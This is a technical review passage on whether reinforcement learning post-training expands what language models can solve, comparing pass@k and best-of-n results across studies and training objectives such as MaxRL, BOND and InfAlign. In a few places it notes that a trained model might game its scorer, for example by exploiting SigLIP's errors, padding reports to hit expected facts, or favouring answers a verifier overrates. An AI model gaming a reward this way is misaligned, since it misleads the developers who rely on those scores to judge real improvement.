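In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports a practitioner's experiment on a small computing budget. After 200 steps of RLVR on mathematics, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points on a set of 30 problems, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand", at least with this recipe.

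Pass@64 fell by one problem, from 20 solved to 19. Two batches from the same model could easily differ by this much, because a rare success may appear in one and not the other. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed, but ten is a small sample. Even if training had made a quarter of such problems solvable, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 6% of the time.

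This checkpoint also did worse on AIME in the model's longer reasoning mode, where accuracy fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. Another 14B run, which trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, scored 46.7%. Damage from updating all the weights may therefore partly explain the lack of new solutions. Verma cancelled a longer run because of the pass@64 result, but notes that training with more steps and more varied tasks might still expand what the model can do.

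## When does reinforcement learning reach answers the starting model could not?

In most of the mathematics experiments, the starting model matched the trained one after tens or hundreds of attempts. Other researchers report cases where it did not, mostly on tasks with many steps. How strongly these cases suggest that training reached new answers depends on how rare an answer must be before sampling becomes an impractical way to find it.

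Suppose a model's chance of giving a good answer to some prompt is $e^{-30}$, or about one in $10^{13}$, which puts good answers 30 nats away. At 1,000 samples a second, the first good answer would take more than 300 years on average. If training made such answers common, they would still have been "already in the model", but in practice nobody could have got one by sampling.

That figure has to be the probability of giving any good answer, because every long text is improbable on its own. If an answer has 100 tokens and the starting model gives each one a probability of a half, always producing that exact text would take a KL divergence of about 69 nats, even if the starting model gives an equally good answer in other words every time. A large KL divergence also doesn't show that training reached answers the starting model could not. If training taught a model to open every answer with a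 sentence that the starting model used once in $10^{13}$ answers, the divergence would be about 30 nats, but the answers might be no better.

### Small gains over many steps

A task can be 30 nats away even if none of its steps is hard. The earlier twenty-step example would be about that far away if it had 43 steps, each completed half the time. The table shows how small gains per step multiply over two and ten steps, assuming the steps are independent and all must succeed.

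| Success rate per step | Two-step task, one attempt | Ten-step task, one attempt | Ten-step task, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 60% | 36% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | over 99.9% |

A modest improvement in reliability per step, from 50% to 60%, raises the best-of-64 success rate on the ten-step task from 6% to 32%. On the two-step task, that rate was already near 100%, so the same training would not appear to improve the best the model can do.

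The table also suggests that a model could learn a task it almost never completes by training on a shorter one first. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail the ten-step task 99% of the time, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. On a two-step task, all eight fail only 10% of the time. If both tasks use the same kinds of step, the model can improve on the short one and then complete the long one. Real agents can sometimes recover from a bad step, for example by trying another search when one fails. But if the model always gets one necessary step wrong, improving the others won't help it complete the task.

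### Counting attempts and turns separately

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its success depends on how many attempts it gets and how many tool calls it may make in each. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) account for both with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may use up to $T$ tool calls. When $T=0$, this is ordinary pass@k.

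They define the capability boundary of a model $\pi$ as the set of problems it can solve with unlimited attempts:

$$\mathcal{B}_T(\pi)=\Big\{q:\ \lim_{k\to\infty}\text{PASS@}(k,T)(q,\pi)>0\Big\}$$

Training expands capability if the trained model can solve at least one problem that the starting model cannot. It improves efficiency on a problem if both models can solve it and the trained model has the higher PASS@(1,T).

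Read literally, the first definition makes expansion almost impossible, for the same reason that non-zero probability fails as a standard. Zhai and colleagues replace the limit with 64 attempts in their experiments. A problem therefore counts as outside the measured boundary if the model fails it 64 times, but by the earlier bound, the model's success rate on it could still be as high as 4.6%.

Zhai and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Qwen had already trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and fine-tuned another on one worked search for each of those questions. For each question, the model could search ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer after minor clean-up, such as removing "a" and "the".

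The models were then tested on 100 problems of each of three kinds. Comparison questions need two facts that the agent can look up in either order. Bridge questions need two searches in sequence. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", for example, the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. The third kind, competition mathematics without the search tool, served as a control.

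| Problems solved within 64 attempts | Starting model | Fine-tuned | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Measured against the starting model, the expansion counts are identical for bridge and comparison questions, though Zhai and colleagues call the expansion substantial on bridge questions and small on comparison questions. The two types differ in the effect of fine-tuning, which helped on comparison questions but gained three problems and lost seven on bridge questions.

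Five problems gained and one lost is also weak evidence. If training made no difference, each problem whose result changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The 4% figure doesn't account for how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

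On bridge questions, the RL model did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). It pulled ahead at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern in mathematics. This result also makes format learning an unlikely explanation, since a model that had only learned to phrase answers in the form the checker accepts should have improved on the first attempt too.

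A better rival explanation is that the RL model varies its searches more. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, it tried 45.5 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 14.7 for the fine-tuned model. A model that varies its attempts more can do worse on the first and better over 64, as it can at a higher temperature. Zhai and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.7 and left other temperatures to future work, so the starting model might have closed the gap with a different setting or a few hundred more attempts. However, rewarding variety directly did not produce a larger gain. A version of the RL model that earned a bonus for finding new combinations of paragraphs gained four bridge questions and lost three.

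The RL model did not learn to carry out longer searches. Like the starting model, it stopped benefiting from extra turns after two. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training shifted the model towards those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. They argue that most of the change is in how the model reasons about what it has found, because the starting model assigned lower probability to the RL model's reasoning than to its search queries. They tested this more directly by giving each model the other's search results and comparing the answers, but the differences of one to two points were smaller than the sampling error of about four.

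As with the hard prompt in the earlier example, reweighting of this kind can still count as expansion at 64 attempts.

### KARL: two attempts against sixteen

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. The data company Databricks trained agents to search document collections, starting from GLM 4.5 Air, which was already a capable agent. It trained one version, KARL-TREC, on biomedical questions, such as what evidence supports the effectiveness of mRNA vaccines against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agent searches a collection of abstracts and writes a report, which is scored on the expected facts it contains. Three rounds of reinforcement learning raised the average score from 66 to 85.

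Databricks also measured max@k, the highest score among $k$ attempts. It rose at every $k$ in every round. After the third round, one attempt by the trained model scored as well as the starting model's best of eight, and the trained model's best of two scored higher than the starting model's best of 16.

*KARL* takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen, because sharpening should leave max@k largely unchanged at large $k$. But ideal reweighting would give nearly the same numbers. If one trained answer matches the best of eight, the earlier formula implies that two should match the best of 16, and KARL-TREC did at least that well. The result is strong evidence that training can raise the best of a small number of attempts. It doesn't show that the trained model can do anything the starting model would fail to do in a few hundred attempts.

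Repeated rounds of training could eventually reach much rarer answers. A model that matches the best of eight samples gives the very best answers about eight times as often, which is three doublings. If training could keep doubling their frequency, an answer 30 nats away would become common after about 43 doublings. Each round needs only good answers that the latest model can sample, so the starting model would never have to produce the final ones. Nobody has shown that the gains continue for that long, although KARL-TREC had not levelled off after three rounds.

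Part of the gain may come from how the reports are scored, because a model can include more of the expected facts by writing longer reports, without getting better at finding evidence. The test set also has only 65 questions.

A second piece of evidence comes from KARL-BCP, a version Databricks trained to identify a person or thing from several clues scattered across web documents. Databricks gave the starting model 16 attempts at each question and trained only on the questions it got right in some attempts but not all. Of the questions the starting model had failed all 16 times, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once in 16 new attempts. It also solved, at least once, every question the starting model had always solved.

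Some of that 37.2% would have appeared without any training. If the starting model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and then a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 more. A second batch of attempts from the starting model would show how many questions go from unsolved to solved by luck.

### Better notes, fewer steps

These searches can run to 200 steps, too long for the model to keep everything it has read in its context. When the history reaches a set length, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Databricks included this step in the reinforcement learning, then tested how much it mattered by having one model search and another write the summaries.

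| Model that searches | Summaries by GLM 4.5 Air | Summaries by KARL-BCP |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| KARL-BCP | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Replacing only the summariser raised the starting model's accuracy by ten points, while replacing only the searcher raised it by two. Most of the improvement on this task therefore came from keeping the right information, which the model does repeatedly in a long search. A modest improvement in summarising can have a large effect on the final answer, because dropping a crucial name from one summary makes every later step worse.

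Both models had the same tools and step limit, so extra resources don't explain the difference. The trained model used fewer steps. GLM 4.5 Air often ran to the 200-step limit without settling on an answer, and the median length of the attempts used for training fell from 50 steps to 20 once the trained model produced them. Learning to stop in time improves reliability, but on a long task it can turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

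The advantage shrinks when users combine many attempts. Databricks trained another version on both tasks and compared it with GLM 4.5 Air on the biomedical questions. The trained version led by 14 points with one attempt each, and by 5.9 points when a model merged 20 attempts into one answer. It also stayed ahead with 20 attempts on the four tasks it had not been trained on, though its lead on questions about financial reports was only 1.9 points.

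### Pictures written as code

In the earlier study of a model that writes code to draw pictures, the estimate that the starting model would need a million samples or more to catch up was an extrapolation. It also depends on how the pictures were scored. SigLIP, a program that rates how well a picture matches its caption, supplied both the reward and the best-of-n score. A trained model that had learned to exploit SigLIP's errors would therefore score well at every $n$, and the starting model might need an enormous number of samples to do the same by chance.

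*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* also reports other measures that make pure exploitation unlikely. The score on a test made up of questions about the finished picture rose from 0.325 to 0.596. The overall score from a separate judge model, which rated whether pictures had the right colours, positions and numbers of objects, rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. However, these scores are for ordinary samples, so they don't show whether the best of many samples improved by the same amount.

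Format learning may be less of a problem, because the baseline had already had 30 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was zero unless the code produced a picture and the answer followed the required layout, so the model had probably learned some of those basics by then. The later gains seem to come from building pictures out of more parts. The model drew a motorcycle in four parts at step 30 and in eight at step 900, still using the same few shapes, such as rectangles, circles and lines. As in the ten-step example, many small choices must all go right. Drawing more parts also makes the later model's programs longer, so each of its attempts takes more compute than one of the baseline's.

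### Reinforcement learning before any worked examples

The studies so far began with models that had already been through supervised training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning without that step. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies at intervals. They then applied GRPO directly to the copies on school-level word problems, rewarding the right final answer in the right format.

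After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Pass@8 and pass@32 also rose substantially. With 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone matched the pass@1 of the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model was given no worked solutions after pretraining.

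Bansal and colleagues used the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably. Reinforcement learning then followed the familiar pattern, raising pass@1 further and slightly lowering pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning refined what the model had already learned.

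This comparison is useful because it changes the starting point and keeps the questions the same. It shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always leave pass@32 flat or lower. But it doesn't show that the untouched model lacked the answers. At a success rate of 2%, a model would solve a problem within 32 attempts less than half the time, so sharpening alone could raise pass@32 substantially. Even 32 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 9%.

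Better formatting is a serious alternative explanation for the gain. The early copies could not reliably follow a request to answer a question, so the researchers gave them eight worked examples in each prompt, the number that produced the best results. The trained models got none. If an early copy sometimes reached the right number but kept writing until the checker could no longer find it, training would raise both pass@1 and pass@32 by teaching the model to stop. Briefly training the early copies on format alone before the comparison would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

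The early results also depended on the random seed. Some copies pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens did not improve with certain seeds, and the reported figures leave out those failed runs. The figures therefore show what reinforcement learning can achieve at that stage, but overstate what a developer should expect from one attempt.

On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone was less effective than supervised fine-tuning. Quadrupling the model's size raised its scores but not its gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data increased that gain substantially, while drawing more attempts per question during reinforcement learning made no difference to the final result. The copies with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it. Bansal and colleagues also cite a 2025 study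 by Zhang, Neubig and Yue that links the minimum a model needs to benefit from reinforcement learning with its basic skills and the difficulty of the training problems. Both studies are consistent with the coverage argument that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do from a base that pretraining has to supply.

Enough worked solutions could extend it further. The fine-tuned model described above was trained on one solution per question. With about 23 per question, supervised fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. Having only one worked search per question may also explain why fine-tuning did so badly on the bridge questions, where the model lost most of the variety in its outputs.

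### Is the gain just longer thinking?

A trained model may solve more problems because it spends longer on each one. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that this accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. He compares two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 was somewhat better at the same length of reasoning, but much more of its improvement came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

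Ord then compares how much accuracy improves with more computing power in training and with more when answering. On OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, using 100 times more computing power to answer raised accuracy on AIME problems from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first improvement would take 10,000 times more training. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

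If Ord is right, comparing one attempt from each model favours the trained model. A user could draw about 30 answers from the starting model with the tokens used for one answer 30 times as long. A fairer test of the best each model can do would give both the same total number of tokens. The longer answer could still be worth more, because 30 short attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the right one, and because some problems need more steps than fit in a short attempt. The trained model can also use a long chain of thought, which the starting model could not.

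Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, so long answers may not stay expensive. Ord notes another objection to his view, that reasoning models still beat their base models on mathematics and science tests even with thinking turned off. The Sonnet comparison is also limited, because Ord can say only that the newer model was probably built from the older one, and any other changes Anthropic made between them would count as effects of reinforcement learning.

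Longer thinking doesn't explain every case of expansion. Zhai and colleagues limited every model to five searches, and turns beyond the second didn't help. KARL's multi-task version cost less per question than GLM 4.5 Air and scored six points higher across all six tasks. On the biomedical questions, the median attempt in the training data grew from four steps to six after the first round. At those lengths, two trained attempts would take about as many steps as three untrained ones, but they outperformed 16.

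### Which of these conditions RLHF meets

Reinforcement learning has increased what a model can solve in a given number of attempts on tasks where the starting model occasionally succeeded but still often failed within that number. Some RLHF tasks meet this condition. GopherCite's supervised model failed on 42% of the ELI5 questions even with best-of-64, and its RL version did better on ELI5.

Long tasks are a second condition, since small improvements at each step compound into large ones overall. RLHF for a chatbot usually rewards a single reply. WebGPT was an exception, with many searches and clicks before each answer, yet its best-of-64 still stayed about level. This may be partly because OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of people doing the same task. Bansal and colleagues saw pass@32 stop rising when supervised training came before reinforcement learning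 in this way, and ordinary RLHF follows the same order by design. The agents in the other two studies had also had supervised training, but not on worked examples of the tasks they then practised, so the overlap between the two stages may matter more than their order.

The clearest cases also used a reward tied to known answers or facts. RLHF instead relies on a reward model, which is likely to be least reliable on answers much better than those in its training data, the kind that expansion would produce. The KL penalty is a smaller obstacle than it looks. In OpenAI's summarisation work, the model could typically move about 10 nats of KL divergence from the starting model before quality declined. An ideal procedure could use that much to raise the chance of a good answer from one in $10^{13}$ to about 35%. A real run would not find such a rare answer to reinforce unless a series of smaller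 improvements led to it.

Repeated rounds are the condition RLHF can most easily meet. The Anthropic models that roughly matched or beat best-of-64 had been retrained this way, with new human comparisons from which the reward model could learn about the better answers. WebGPT's reinforcement learning used one fixed reward model. The two projects differed in too many other ways to attribute Anthropic's result to the extra rounds, but a developer could test their effect directly by giving one copy of a model fresh comparisons after each round and another copy the same number of comparisons all at once.

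## Can training be designed to raise the best of n?

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to raise the average score of a single answer. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem half the time. Both average 50%, so a pass/fail objective ranks them equally. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the first model still solves only one, while the second almost certainly solves both. In RLHF, the KL penalty pulls the model back towards the starting model's variety, whether or not that variety leads to better answers.

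If a different objective raises best-of-n, its failure to improve in some earlier experiments may come from the usual objective rather than from a limit of reinforcement learning. Some researchers train a model to make one answer as good as the best of many, and others train for the best-of-n result itself.

### Imitating the best of many

Sessa and colleagues designed BOND to make a model's single answers follow the best-of-n distribution. Its loss combines two KL divergences between the trained model $\pi$ and that distribution, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

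$$(1-w)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\|\pi)+w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

To reduce the first term, BOND draws n answers from the starting model, keeps the best and fine-tunes on it. This term is large if the trained model rarely gives an answer that best-of-n would often give, so reducing it keeps the output broad. To reduce the second term, BOND samples answers from the trained model and uses reinforcement learning to reward those that rank at a high percentile among the starting model's answers. This term is large if the trained model gives answers that best-of-n would rarely give, so reducing it narrows the output.

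In a test on news summaries, training with an equal mix of the two terms brought the model close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures. The mix also reached about the same reward percentiles as the second term alone, while the first term alone reached lower ones. The reward came from a learned model that predicts whether a summary follows from its article, not from a program that checks answers.

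Imitating best-of-64 directly takes a lot of compute, because each training example requires 64 samples. BOND instead trains the model to imitate the best of two answers from an anchor model. The anchor is at first the starting model, and after each round the improved model replaces it. If the imitation were perfect, six rounds would give best-of-64, since $2^6=64$. In the summary test, versions with a fixed anchor and n of 4, 8 or 16 soon stopped improving, while the version with a moving anchor kept gaining reward.

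The anchor also helps to tell very good answers apart, because samples from an improved anchor are harder to beat than samples from the starting model. BOND estimated an answer's percentile by comparing it with 16 samples. If those samples come from the starting model, answers at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles will both beat all 16 about 85% of the time, and so receive the same estimate.

Imitation aims for a better single answer, so it doesn't inherently make best-of-1 worse. In theory it also raises the ceiling, according to the earlier formula for repeated best-of-n. But the summary tests measured only single answers, so they don't show whether the trained model kept enough variety for the ceiling to rise.

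Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Faster WIND* that if best-of-n training is repeated endlessly, with nothing pulling the model back towards the starting model, it approaches a model that no other model beats more than half the time. When a reward model's scores determine the winner and no answers tie, that final model always gives the single highest-scoring answer. Drawing 64 answers then gains nothing over drawing one, and the answer may be a bad one that the reward model overrates. Mixing some of the starting model back in at each round prevents this. Their method, WIND, approximates the end point with less sampling than BOND, and they report results as good or better.

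*Faster WIND* also describes BoNBoN, a method in which Gui and colleagues train a model on both the best and the worst of n samples, so it learns what to avoid as well as what to copy. They report that the trained model often wins against the starting model, while little else about its answers changes. Both methods learn from preference rewards and aim to improve single answers.

### Rewarding the top of the range

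In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) train directly for the comparison that matters here, in which both models draw n answers and a selector picks each model's best. They prove that the ideal model for this comparison also solves an ordinary RLHF problem with a different reward. A developer can therefore keep the usual training algorithm and change only the reward.

Their method first converts each reward score into a percentile $u$ among the starting model's answers to the same prompt. It then transforms the percentile to suit the number of answers. Their general formula implies that, when answers don't tie, the right reward for best-of-n is

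$$R(u)\;\propto\;\int_0^u F(v)^{n-1}\,v^{n-1}\,dv$$

where $F(v)$ is the chance that one answer from the trained model falls at or below position $v$. Before training, $F(v)=v$, and the reward is proportional to $u^{2n-1}$. For a single answer this is just the percentile. For best-of-4 it is $u^7$, so a median answer earns less than 1% of the top reward and an answer at the 90th percentile earns 48%. BOND's logarithmic reward does the reverse, since it mainly discourages bad answers.

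The ideal reward changes as the model trains, because $F$ changes. Solving for both exactly is impractical for a real language model, so Balashankar and colleagues use fixed transformations. They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on Reddit summaries, and a separate judge model picked the winners. They report gains of up to 3–8% in best-of-n win rates over other RLHF methods. This is the most direct evidence here that changing the objective can raise best-of-n with preference rewards, though it relies on a model's judgments rather than people's.

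The method should somewhat lower the win rate at best-of-1. Training on the plain percentile already gives the best single-answer win rate for a given KL divergence, so an ideal model trained on $u^7$ can't exceed it. The extra gains from $u^7$ come from riskier answers, which help when a selector can discard the failures.

### Moving effort to hard prompts

With a pass/fail reward, there is no need to trade good answers for excellent ones. On any single prompt, whatever raises pass@1 also raises pass@64, so the two objectives differ only in how they divide effort between prompts. If $p$ is a prompt's success rate, differentiating $\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$ gives

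$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

Here $\nabla p$ is the direction in which to change the model to raise its success rate, and $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the weight the objective puts on that prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises pass@1, where the weight is always 1. For pass@64, the weight is 34 at $p=0.01$ and practically zero at $p=0.5$, where pass@64 is already near 100%.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such weights and introduces MaxRL, a method that keeps some weight on every prompt. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for three success rates.

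| Objective | Weight at 1% success | Weight at 50% | Weight at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Pass@64 | 34 | about 0 | about 0 |
| MaxRL with 64 samples | 47 | 2 | 1 |

These weights multiply $\nabla p$, which is small on a hard prompt. The same small increase in the log-odds of success raises $p$ about 25 times as much when $p$ is 50% as when it is 1%, so ordinary reinforcement learning pushes much harder on the 50% prompt. MaxRL pushes about equally on both, while pass@64 training has almost no effect on the 50% prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that GRPO's high weight on very easy prompts may also contribute to the fall in pass@k seen in other studies.

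Ignoring the prompt the model solves 50% of the time does little harm if users always draw 64 answers and have a checker. But a user who draws one answer gets a wrong one half the time, and training only on pass@64 gives the model almost no signal to improve that.

### Training with the selector in the loop

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, 2024) tested best-of-n training on mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on competition problems from MATH. In one version, a learned verifier (a model that estimates whether an answer is correct) picked the highest-scoring of 32 answers during training, and the reward depended on whether that answer was correct.

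This raised best-of-32 accuracy with the same verifier from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-answer (best-of-1) accuracy from 22% to 26%. Both rose by about four points, so choosing among 32 answers helped no more than before.

Another version, which used the true answer as the selector during training, raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32. On the code benchmark HumanEval, a third version raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

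No version did best on both measures. Training with the learned verifier barely changed pass@32, and training with the true answer improved the verifier's picks much less than training with the verifier did. Before training, a batch of 32 contained a correct answer 60% of the time, but the verifier's pick was right only 26.8% of the time. A model can therefore improve the verifier's picks without solving any new problems, by writing correct answers that the verifier rates highly or avoiding wrong ones that it overrates. The same could happen in RLHF, where the selector is also a learned model.

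### MaxRL

MaxRL makes one small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the usual update adds up the contributions of the successful answers and divides by the number of samples, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of successes instead. A prompt with one success in 16 attempts then gets about as much total weight as a prompt with eight. Averaged over many batches, and leaving out a term that only reduces noise, the update is

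$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

The first factor is the chance that the batch contains at least one success. The right-hand side shows that MaxRL trains for pass@1 through pass@N together, with later terms counting less. As $N$ grows, the weight approaches $1/p$, and the objective becomes the logarithm of the success rate. That resembles pretraining, which maximises the log-probability of the correct next token. But the model still learns nothing from a prompt when every attempt fails, which happens in 85% of batches of 16 at a 1% success rate.

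The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 attempts per problem and 1,000 training steps. They tested each model on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight comparisons, MaxRL raised pass@k above both the starting model and a GRPO-trained model. Its pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. With a perfect checker, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same result. Because MaxRL's answers were longer, it probably reduced computation by less than it reduced the number of samples.

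Any disadvantage MaxRL had at best-of-1 appeared mainly early in training. In a smaller experiment on GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes through the same problems. GRPO reached its highest best-of-1 score after about ten passes, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30. A developer who stopped at ten passes would have had a less reliable model with MaxRL than with GRPO.

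MaxRL also beat PKPO (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025), which trains only to maximise pass@k for a chosen k. These tests used k = 16.

| Test | Measure | PKPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a maze | pass@1 | 74.5% | 84.4% |
| | pass@16 | 76.7% | 92.2% |
| GSM8K | pass@1 | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| | pass@16 | 53.6% | 60.3% |

PKPO did worse even on pass@16, the measure it was built to maximise. One possible reason is that it gives a prompt less weight as the success rate rises, so it learns little from prompts of middling difficulty that could have helped on harder ones. However, MaxRL's developers ran the comparison themselves and kept the other training settings at their defaults, which may not have suited PKPO.

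### Three more problems solved

To test for expansion, the researchers drew 4,096 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 from each of three versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. The starting model and the GRPO model each solved 23 problems at least once, and the MaxRL model solved 27. The MaxRL model solved every problem that either of the others did, plus three that neither did.

Three problems are very little evidence. The MaxRL model gave only 15 correct answers to them in 12,288 attempts, or about one in 800. At that rate, a batch of 64 would contain a correct answer less than 8% of the time, so the result has almost no effect on best-of-64. The starting model might also have solved them with more attempts. By the 95% bound used earlier, 4,096 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as about one in 1,400.

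Luck could also explain the 15 correct answers, since random guesses on AIME problems would be right about 12 times in 12,288 attempts. That estimate is rough, because a model's wrong answers aren't spread evenly over the possible numbers, but someone would need to check the reasoning behind the 15 before treating them as new solutions.

The researchers also found that the starting model gave these 15 answers much lower probability than 15 of its own wrong answers. This is weak evidence of new abilities, since a model normally gives high probability to text it has written. A better comparison would use the MaxRL model's answers to problems that both models can solve. If the starting model gave those equally low probability, the gap would reflect a difference in style.

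The broader pass@k results are stronger evidence because they cover more problems and two model sizes. They show that at least some of the decline under GRPO comes from the choice of objective, since MaxRL used the same training problems and the same number of attempts.

A version of MaxRL for graded rewards was tested on mazes, where shorter paths scored higher, and it beat GRPO on both the average and the best of 32 attempts. This version divides by the average reward, which must be positive, so adding an arbitrary constant to a preference reward model's scores would change how much weight each prompt receives. To use it for RLHF, a developer would first have to choose a scale for the scores, perhaps by using percentiles as *InfAlign* does.

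### Looking for answers the model rarely gives

A new objective cannot reinforce a good answer that never appears in training. In online preference training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and people or a reward model compare them. Some researchers add a bonus for unusual answers so the comparisons cover more of what the model could write.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds this bonus to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The bonus is roughly one divided by the square root of how often similar answers have appeared. Since long answers almost never repeat exactly, a small network estimates the count. Each time an answer appears, the algorithm gives it a fresh set of random labels, each +1 or −1, and the network learns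 to predict them. If an answer appears $m$ times, the best prediction is the average of its labels. The square of that average has an expected value of $1/m$, so the network's output can be used to estimate the count.

After three rounds of training, Zephyr-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of instruction following, was 26.9% with the bonus and 22.2% with ordinary online DPO. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 35.5% and 33.2%. The feedback came from a small preference-ranking model. These gains are for single answers (best-of-1), so exploration did not make single answers worse. A bonus five times as large gave Llama 3 a smaller gain. Zephyr's answers also grew longer in the last round, perhaps because longer answers look more novel.

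Exploration also depends on which answers people compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that comparing a strong answer with a weak one reveals little about how good the strong one is, because it nearly always wins. Suppose two strong answers score 6 and 7 on the Bradley-Terry scale and a weak answer scores 0. The answer scoring 6 beats the weak one 99.75% of the time, and the answer scoring 7 beats it 99.91% of the time. Telling the strong answers apart by comparing each with the weak one would take about 5,500 comparisons per answer, while comparing them directly would take about 15. For earlier methods, the number of comparisons proven to be enough grew exponentially with the range of rewards.

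Their algorithm avoids this by giving the bonus for a possible improvement in the chance of winning, rather than in the reward, and by regularly replacing the model that supplies the opposing answers with a more recent version. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs then grows only polynomially with the reward range. This matters for the ceiling because a reward model trained mostly on easy comparisons may be unable to rank a model's best answers.

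The proof is about the average quality of single answers, and so are Bai and colleagues' tests. A model can explore widely during training and still settle on one kind of answer by the end. Exploration would then improve best-of-1, but best-of-64 would be little better than best-of-1.

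## Where do the gains from alignment training come from?

A flat best-of-64 can seem to settle where the benefits of alignment training come from. The argument has four steps:

1. RLHF leaves best-of-64 nearly unchanged.
2. The starting model could therefore already give answers as good as the trained model's best.
3. So alignment training selects among existing answers and doesn't teach new ones.
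4. So the gains come from pretraining.

The first step fits WebGPT, though the evidence there comes from one pair of models. It does not fit GopherCite's ELI5 questions. Even if we grant the first step, the second follows only for someone who has the selector, because picking at random from 64 answers is no better than drawing one.

In GopherCite's test on short factual questions, for example, the supervised model's large gain from best-of-64 depended entirely on the reward model that chose among the 64 answers. The good answers were already among them, but the reward model had learned to recognise them from people's ratings.

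This weakens the third step too. A model that selects well on new prompts has learned which of its possible answers people want, though the amount of information learned can be small. WebGPT's reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons, each labelled better, worse or equal. A choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits, so the labels held at most about three kilobytes in total. Pretraining supplied far more information, but drawing more samples from the starting model would not have supplied the information in the labels.

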